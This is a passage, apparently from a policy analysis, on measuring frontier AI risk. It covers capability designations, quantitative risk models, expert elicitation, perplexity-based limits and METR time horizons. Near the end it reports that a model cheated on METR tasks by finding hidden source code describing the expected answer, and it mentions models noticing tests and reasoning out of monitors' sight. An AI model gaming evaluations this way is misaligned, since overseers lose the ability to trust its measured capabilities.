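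OpenAI did not behave this way with Astra, nor did Anthropic with Opus 4. Both applied strong protections while the question was open, and OpenAI stopped work that did not comply. But OpenAI did wait in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, where it treated the duty as dependent on proof and so had little reason to look for proof. The danger therefore comes from making duties conditional on confirmation. If the same duties apply at "not ruled out" and "shown", a company that leaves the status provisional only avoids the cost of finding out.

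Outsiders might also ignore a provisional label, or be unable to tell whether a company had ignored it. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post from the week after that product's release, complained that OpenAI had not said whether its High security controls were in place, and added that outsiders could not check such a claim anyway. This is a serious problem, but it applies equally to confirmed labels.

A label that doesn't say whether it is precautionary or confirmed misleads people more over time. A developer that designates models at a 5% cut-off will raise many false alarms. Of twenty models that each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, about one will be. If all twenty are simply called High, the public will see the company repeatedly withdraw the label or keep labels that nobody believes, and either would make the next one easier to dismiss. If the company had marked them "not ruled out", the public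 would have expected about nineteen withdrawals.

Readers also seem to understand the distinction when a company states it up front. After OpenAI's August announcement, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* likewise said Astra "may have reached" the threshold. Neither outlet changed "cannot rule out" to "hits", as Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex had done. However, two news articles written for people who follow the industry are thin evidence.

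## Estimating the probability and size of harm

Risk modelling tries to estimate how likely an AI model is to contribute to a disaster and how bad the disaster would be. A designation such as "High, not ruled out" includes neither estimate. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have used risk modelling for decades, and several research groups have begun to adapt their methods to AI.

An analyst chooses a way harm could happen, breaks it into stages, and estimates how each stage would go with and without help from AI. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of outcomes. A company or regulator can then compare that range with a risk threshold, a limit it has already set on the probability and size of harm.

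### A worked example

Suppose criminals break into companies, steal their data and demand money not to publish it. An analyst believes that 50 groups are able to do this to large companies, that each has a 10% chance of trying in a given year, and that 2% of attempts succeed. (All the numbers are invented.) The expected number of successful attacks is

50 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year

or about one every ten years.

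The 2% success rate is the product of the probabilities of several stages. A group might have a 20% chance of getting into the network, then a 40% chance of reaching valuable data, then a 25% chance of being paid, which multiply to 2%. If an AI model writes better deceptive emails, raising the first figure to 32%, and helps the group find its way around the network, raising the second to 50%, but doesn't make victims more likely to pay, the success rate becomes 0.32 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 4%. The expected number of successes is then 0.2 a year. Each improvement looks modest, but together they double the risk, which a company could easily miss if it tested each skill separately.

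AI could also change the other inputs. If it made attacks so cheap that each group had a 20% chance of trying, the expected number would double again, to 0.4.

To include the size of the harm, the analyst multiplies by the cost of each success. If each success costs $20 million, the expected loss rises from $2 million to $4 million a year, so AI adds $2 million a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating this added risk as an amount, not a percentage. It gives the example that the same percentage increase means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

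### Putting ranges on the inputs

Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each of these numbers lies in the range below. The range for success with AI is the widest because nobody has yet observed criminals using the new model.

| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of groups | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Yearly chance that each group attacks | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Success rate without AI | 1% | 2% | 4% |
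| Success rate with AI | 1% | 4% | 16% |

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input, multiplies them, records the answer and repeats this many thousands of times. If the draws treat half the best guess and twice the best guess as equally likely, the recorded answers look like this:

| Successful attacks a year | Middle estimate | 90% range | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.33 | 0.13 |
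| With AI | 0.2 | 0.04 to 1.1 | 0.34 |

The high end of the range with AI is about thirty times the low end, although no single input was uncertain by more than a factor of sixteen. The average is above the middle estimate because a few very bad cases raise it. The ranges with and without AI overlap so much that the analyst can't be sure AI makes any difference, even though her best guess is that it doubles the risk.

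These ranges assume that the analyst's errors are unrelated, so an overestimate of one input often cancels an underestimate of another. If she misjudges criminals in general, all her estimates may be wrong in the same direction. In the extreme case, where the three inputs always rise and fall together, the range with AI runs from 25 × 5% × 1% = 0.0125 to 100 × 20% × 16% = 3.2.

### Comparing the estimate with a limit

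Suppose a regulator allows at most 0.3 successful attacks a year. With AI, the median estimate is 0.2, which is within the limit, but the mean is 0.34, which is above it. In the simulation, the true figure has about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.3. A risk threshold must therefore specify which number counts, or a company can choose whichever one it likes.

A risk limit must also specify which kinds of accident it covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit covering more kinds should be looser. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The limit must also specify a period. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's planning cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several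 years to develop.

Other industries offer little guidance on how strict the limit should be. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from an annual probability of one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Regulators mostly seem to have copied each other's numbers, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. The benefits of AI are so broad that copying these limits may not be reasonable.

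Companies can use a risk threshold directly, by comparing it with the estimate for each model before release, or use it to decide where to put a capability threshold. In the example, the limit of 0.3 allows a success rate of

0.3 / (50 × 0.10) = 6%

so the capability threshold should be the point at which a model could raise the success rate from 2% to 6%. The company would then only have to test for that ability, and would not need a new estimate of the number of criminal groups for every release.

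Koessler and colleagues prefer this second use for now. They suggest that risk estimates should inform decisions but not settle them, because the estimates are still unreliable. They still see advantages in having the limit. A company that sets one in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also compare cyber and biology in the same units, so that it doesn't spend heavily on the smaller danger.

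The greatest weakness is that the company has a reason to keep the estimate low. If our analyst worked for the developer, she could lower her estimate of the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 5%, and nobody could prove her wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different people estimate different stages. Dividing the work makes it harder for one person to skew the total, but the company would still choose the estimators.

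### From a test score to a probability

The success rate with AI is the most important number in the example and the hardest to obtain. Developers have many test scores, but none of these is the probability that a real criminal succeeds.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, tried to bridge this gap by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how likely a criminal group is to create and deploy working malware once it has tricked its way into a large American company. Professional forecasters had estimated this probability at 25% without AI. The researchers chose five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 such tasks, and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts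 estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

The participants first answered alone, then saw each other's answers and discussed them, then answered again. This follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which doesn't require them to agree. The researchers combined the final estimates mathematically and put the group's chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

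The two groups of experts disagreed about what the puzzles show. Members of one group thought that a model able to solve difficult puzzles would greatly help criminals, many of whom have limited skills. Members of the other thought that real malware development is messier than any puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model. For the second-easiest puzzle, which took the fastest human team 42 minutes, final estimates were between 35% and 45% for everyone in the more worried group, and 27% or 28% for everyone in the other.

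This was a two-hour pilot study. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them because of misunderstandings. One expert lowered their answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. But the disagreement between the groups probably matters more than the sample size, because more experts would not have settled whether puzzles predict real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles wouldn't help either, and that researchers should instead run trials comparing people's success with and without AI.

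An alternative is to measure an attacker's costs instead of probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. They asked experts which steps of an attack take at least 10% of the attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. This requires less guesswork, but someone still has to estimate how many more attacks criminals would launch if attacks cost less.

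### Nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is SaferAI's largest attempt. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the paper breaks an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 hacker tactics. It assumes that an attacker must succeed at every step included, so it multiplies the probabilities of the steps, as in the worked example.

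The figures without AI come from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, mostly from the two or three years before criminals adopted AI widely. For the figures with AI, the researchers tied each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They then calculated the risk at two levels of ability, that of the best models in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, and that of a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since, and Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that today's best may be closer to the higher level, though it is a different test.

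Getting human estimates was slow. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small companies, where criminals lock a victim's files as well as stealing them. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each, in two rounds.

For the remaining eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. On the model that both the human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times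 the simulated experts'.

At the October 2025 level, AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in two, those for state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned partly that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the figures without AI, which alone can lower the average. In the worked example, the average without AI is 0.13 and the middle estimate is 0.1. An estimator who thought AI changed nothing, but gave a very narrow range around 0.1, would appear to have found that AI cuts the risk by almost a quarter.

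Comparing the human experts is more informative than any of the totals. Their estimates of quantities differed far more than their estimates of probabilities, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some experts were also much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. It measures how sensibly they responded to disagreement, not whether they were right, since the whole group could be wrong. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the latter.

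The simulation takes all its inputs from one expert at a time so that related errors don't cancel out. An expert who is pessimistic about everything therefore produces some very high totals, and the spread of results reflects real disagreement among the experts.

The models leave out several things that could change the totals considerably. They assume that defenders never improve their protections in response, and that attackers always have full access to the AI model's abilities. The models therefore ignore safeguards, although Murray and colleagues note that they could add the chance of getting past safeguards as another factor. No benchmark measured skill at deceiving people, so they used the puzzles as a proxy for that too. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think that the models can help to compare risks and show where better tests are needed.

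They also argue that numbers are valuable because people can prove them wrong. If analysts predict ten times as much damage and the yearly figures don't change, they know they made a mistake. This works for common crimes such as phishing, but it wouldn't work for the extortion example, in which the analyst expects one success every ten years without AI and one every five years with it. A decade of observation could easily fit both rates.

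### Estimating in powers of ten

Given this much uncertainty, it may be better to avoid exact figures. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow a method that became prominent during the Apollo programme and is now common in nuclear power. In their version, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering, for example, a factor of ten. They work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, looking for dangers, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They write down their assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

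As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the likelihood is the product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Suppose a capability certainly exists, the chance of misuse is between 0.1% and 1%, and the chance that misuse causes harm is between 1% and 10%. The chance of harm is then between 0.001% and 0.1%, which covers two bands. Broad bands express what assessors know more honestly, but they are too coarse to show some important changes. In the extortion example, AI doubles the risk from 0.1 to 0.2, but a regulator who looked only at bands would see no difference because both figures are in the band from 0.1 to 1.

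The method's greatest advantage is that it makes assessors search for dangers instead of estimating only the familiar ones. However, it produces a very large number of scenarios, and assessors can never be sure that they have found them all. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may discover ways to fail that its designers had not thought of. A low total on the report card could therefore mean that the system is safe or that the assessors overlooked something.

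### Disasters too rare to count

Estimates are least certain for the harms that worry developers most. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about biological weapons. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

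That is an increase of 1.2 percentage points a year. If it lasted ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 3% to about 14%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year, and since 100,000 is the minimum, the true expectation would be higher.

The increase is also 12,000 times the loosest limit that Koessler and colleagues cite for accidents killing 1,000 people. But those limits usually apply to one kind of installation or activity, while the survey covers the whole world and every AI model, so a single developer's share could be far smaller. Even so, if regulators copied a limit from industry and the experts were roughly right, hardly any highly capable model without strong safeguards could meet it.

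Nobody can check the experts' answer against history. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the probability of 50 years with no such epidemic would be 86%. If it were 1.5%, the probability would still be 47%, so 50 years without one would barely distinguish the two figures. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is well above both figures.

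Researchers can test the same people on questions that will be answered sooner. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports on forecasts of a randomised trial by the organisation Active Site, which measured whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accurate prediction, predicted the results better than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most respondents slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

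This suggests that a panel of only specialists would be a mistake. It doesn't prove that superforecasters are well calibrated on epidemics, meaning that events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Checking that would take hundreds of comparable forecasts about rare disasters, and enough of those disasters would have to happen to estimate how often they occur. Accuracy in predicting a trial is the best substitute available, but predicting what volunteers will do in a laboratory is very different from predicting what terrorists will do in the world.

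The forecasters expected that if a future trial found that AI made people five times better in the laboratory, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. Presumably they thought that laboratory skill is one obstacle among several, and that few people want to cause an epidemic. Such forecasts are useful for setting thresholds, because a company could decide in advance what it will do if a trial finds a fivefold improvement. Murray and colleagues describe similar work by Righetti, who estimated how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

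Respondents' forecasts also moved much closer together once they had seen the trial results and each other's answers. Some of this was probably a reasonable response to evidence, and some may have been conformity. In the malware study, each of the two groups converged around its own argument, and the groups ended up far apart. A narrow range of forecasts within one panel may therefore only reflect discussion among its members.

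The estimates are also weak on the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues' cyber models ask experts for a best guess and a range, and people find it hard to include rare catastrophes in either. If one attack in a thousand does ten thousand times the usual damage, it adds about ten times as much to the expected loss as all the ordinary attacks combined, yet an expert's 90% range would leave it out. The researchers suggest estimating the extremes separately and giving decision-makers the probability that damage exceeds a stated amount.

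### Numbers where they work

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping tiers but defining them by expected harm. A model might be classed as acceptable, risky, dangerous or unacceptable, depending on the chance and size of the harm it could cause. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 5% chance of serious harm or a 95% chance of minor harm might be unacceptable. The memo, published in June 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research programme, presents the conclusions of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

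The memo recommends that analysts make quantitative estimates where they can. If the error would be too large, they should describe a representative set of scenarios and assign tiers according to how much of each could happen. If that is also impossible, they should go back to the capability-based tiers that companies already use.

The memo treats cyber risk as the best candidate for numerical estimates. Security specialists have long experience of measuring risk, victims report many attacks, and small harms should appear before large ones because attackers will break into weak systems before strong ones. Estimates are harder to make in biology, where there may be no small harms to learn from before a large epidemic, and for loss of control over an AI system, which has no record. Numerical estimates are therefore more reliable where the harm is mostly financial than where a mistake could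 not be undone.

The memo is right that numbers should replace words where possible. If "High" in cyber and "High" in biology each came with an estimated chance of, say, $1 billion in damage, a company could see which needed more protection and how much each safeguard is worth. Caputo and colleagues call this approach a risk budget, under which a company may choose any mix of protections that brings its total risk under the limit. They suggest that regulators who don't trust a company's calculations require particular protections, whatever the cost.

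The memo also recommends safety buffers that grow with the uncertainty, to avoid putting a model in too low a tier. In the extortion example, if the regulator required 95% confidence that attacks would stay below 0.3 a year, the model would fail because its range reaches 1.1. But the world without AI would also fail, because its range reaches 0.33. A limit on the added risk would avoid counting crimes against the model that would happen anyway, but the analyst would then have to estimate the difference between two uncertain numbers.

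Murray, Campos and Papadatos from SaferAI helped write the Oxford memo, as did Schuett and Wisakanto, so it is not independent support for SaferAI's methods or for the other proposals above. Few people have worked seriously on this problem, and most of them favour more quantification.

The Frontier Model Forum is more doubtful. It cites the shortage of historical data, unprecedented kinds of failure, and the difficulty of modelling how people and institutions will react to AI. It also thinks that setting a limit would require a broad discussion of values, which no company can hold alone. Evidence from the cyber models supports these doubts. Even in the domain with the best data, Murray and colleagues found that criminals don't publish their failed attacks, victims often hide successful ones, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

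But missing data is a problem for capability thresholds too. When a company decides that a model needs stronger protection once it gives novices "meaningful" help with a biological weapon, it implicitly judges the risk below that point tolerable. Nobody has data for that judgement either, and the wording makes this harder to notice. If an analyst writes down estimates of 50 groups, 10% and 2%, critics can dispute each one.

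### Whether any developer decides this way

There is little sign that any major AI developer has set clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have such limits. The closest they found was Google's 2018 promise to go ahead with materially risky applications only where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. They called this a very vague risk threshold. They also observed that companies mainly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less often how likely that was, although Anthropic planned to consider likelihood in future. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues still described the companies' frameworks as setting thresholds for capabilities but not for risks.

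OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. These figures set only a minimum size of harm. To turn them into a risk threshold, OpenAI would also have to state the highest probability of such an incident that it is willing to accept.

Companies could start using the estimates without basing decisions on them. Each could publish the chain of numbers behind one of its existing thresholds, beginning with cyber, and the level of risk it thinks the threshold allows. Outsiders could then dispute the 10% or the 2%, and after a year or two compare the common attacks with the prediction. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ultimately set the limits themselves, because the public bears the risk, and that a company's own estimates should carry more weight only as they become more reliable.

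## General capability measured on a continuous scale

Risk estimates and capability thresholds both depend on somebody listing the ways a model could do harm, but a model could become dangerous in a way that nobody listed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, therefore wants developers to track general ability on a single scale and agree on limits on that scale. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, proposes using log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

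### How log-perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To test it, developers take text that they kept out of its training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

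Here N is the number of tokens in the test, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first actual token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a test had only three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and L would be their average, 0.77. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 100% would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, here about 2.2, which means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

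This quantity is also called cross-entropy loss. Developers try to reduce it during pretraining, the first long stage of training, when a model learns to predict a vast body of text. OpenAI's test set is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki links to it | Typical probability of the right token |
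| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in cyber and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | Unnamed | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | None yet | Further abilities, which he cannot predict | 50% to 51% |

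The last column shows each score as an average probability (a geometric mean), assuming the scores use natural logarithms. This probability rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and a model that solved problems mathematicians had long thought about.

Pachocki describes AI development as pretraining a model on a large computer and then drawing out its abilities with prompting and further training. On this view, surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, so developers should monitor that stage most closely. Ordinary tests also become too easy as models improve. Those that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 largely had by the time of GPT-4, whereas developers have tracked perplexity throughout.

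Perplexity also has practical advantages over the tests behind most designations. A company can track it during pretraining and stop at a chosen value, without first working out how to get the best performance from a finished model. It can also be measured very precisely. If the negative logarithm varies by about 1.5 from token to token, and the tokens are independent, a million tokens give a margin of error of about 0.003. With only 10,000 tokens, the margin would be 0.03, wider than the range from 0.68 to 0.7. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true margins are larger. Sample size matters here because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

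### The limits that OpenAI proposes

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone they have defined for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because he expects current ways of checking alignment to get worse and models to get better at noticing tests. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared rules for evaluating models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range, and for attacking their safety cases, by the time anyone first uses such a model.

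Suppose the companies chose 0.70 as the first limit. A company whose new model reached 0.70 during pretraining would have to stop training until it met the milestone. The main attraction is that nobody would first have to show that the model was dangerous, because the burden of proof would fall on whoever wanted to continue.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. They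 say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

Neither document gives a number for the first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the second one also leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Reuters, as relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), found that the essay does not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The companies would have to settle all of this before the proposal could bind anyone.

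OpenAI's reason for wanting a shared limit is plausible. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and a company that stops alone at 0.70 gives its rivals time to catch up. But perplexity is a poor fit for the first of the two principles, because it has no human reference point. A score of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not show whether the model is better or worse than people at any kind of thinking.

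### Progress that perplexity misses

Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on OpenAI's own chart, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose from 125.8 to 153.8, and METR's estimate of the length of task a model can complete rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. OpenAI achieved almost all of this improvement by training models further after pretraining and teaching them to reason.

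A limit agreed in 2023 and set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have permitted GPT-5.2. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar scores, so a limit just beyond GPT-4.5 would have permitted GPT-5.5, which completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A company that had reached a perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to move its money from pretraining to reasoning.

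If, as Pachocki could answer, the ability was latent in GPT-4 all along and perplexity measures what a model could become with better methods, the limit is harder to set. Nobody in 2023 knew how much later methods would get out of a model with GPT-4's perplexity, and nobody knows this now about a model at 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the chart. Pachocki says much the same in his essay. He expects new abilities at 0.68 to 0.7 by extrapolating from a handful of one company's models.

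The scale also has an unknown floor, because some text is unpredictable even for an ideal reader. A programmer's choice of variable name is partly arbitrary. Log-perplexity is the sum of two parts:

L = H + D

H is the unpredictability of the text itself, and D is how far the model falls short of the best possible predictions. Better models can reduce only D, and nobody knows H. If H were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would achieve 0.06 of the 0.16 improvement still possible, or about 38%. If H were 0.3, the same step would achieve only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor set by H. If so, each step between evenly spaced limits would allow a larger gain in intelligence as models improved.

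### Comparing and checking the scores

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and this alone can change the score. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file of code add up to 760. If the model's tokenizer, the program that divides up the text, splits the file into 1,000 tokens, log-perplexity is 0.76. If another model predicts the file equally well but its tokenizer produces 900 longer tokens, log-perplexity is 0.84. Only the first model appears to have passed 0.8.

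Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, but Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it doesn't, and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, later models look worse than they are, and part of the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 could be an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, also worries that the measurements produced the chart's shape. Mowshowitz doubts that they did but does not rule it out.

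Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model trained on a lot of code similar to OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code well, even if it is no better at anything else. Pachocki gives the example of his own company's GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose predictions of code are a poor guide to their general ability because of what they were trained on. He hopes that developers will find transferable ways to compare models once they publish more. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Google DeepMind researchers correctly objected that a low score does not prove a model accurate, but this does not count against Pachocki's use of the score, which is to warn of new abilities.

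Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because both the test code and the unreleased models are private. Publishing the code would not help for long, since developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident. An independent assessor could keep a secret collection of fresh text and test every company's models on it. That would require access to the pretrained versions, which companies seldom release, and each company would have to trust that the text did not favour a rival.

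For now, Mowshowitz would settle for every leading developer publishing its scores, even if they can't be compared across companies, because changes between models in the same family are already informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has the human reference point that perplexity lacks. METR collects software tasks, finds or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and runs a model on all of them. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. In simplified form,

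chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a one-hour task, 50% at a four-hour task and 20% at a 16-hour task. The same curve therefore gives a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results up to early 2026:

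| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If companies had agreed to stop at a time horizon of 24 hours, METR could not have determined whether this model was over the limit. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that it reliably failed. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot reliably measure the most capable models, for which a limit would matter most.

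The human times are also uncertain for the longest tasks. For the updated task set it released in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the other 26. The trend changed somewhat depending on which tasks were included. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter and had affected earlier models less. Choices about tasks and statistical methods affect the newest models most because few tasks remain that strong models fail.

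Models have also started to cheat. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol found hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, which is one reason METR did not trust the estimate. By November, METR's staff had concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

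Critics also dispute what the tasks represent, which better error bars would not resolve. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer scores all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circles. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, says that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that all the tasks are in software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that models there complete much shorter tasks in real research work than the trend suggests.

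Marcus's point about reliability matters less for misuse than for ordinary work, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only an occasional success. A time horizon meant to indicate danger might therefore use a success rate below 50%, which would make the horizons even longer and harder to measure.

A model's time horizon without written reasoning fits OpenAI's concern about monitoring better than perplexity does. If the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can monitor a model, the amount of thinking it can do where monitors cannot read it is more relevant than how well it predicts code. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because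 the tasks are close to being too easy for Astra.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score depends on the gap between them:

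expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

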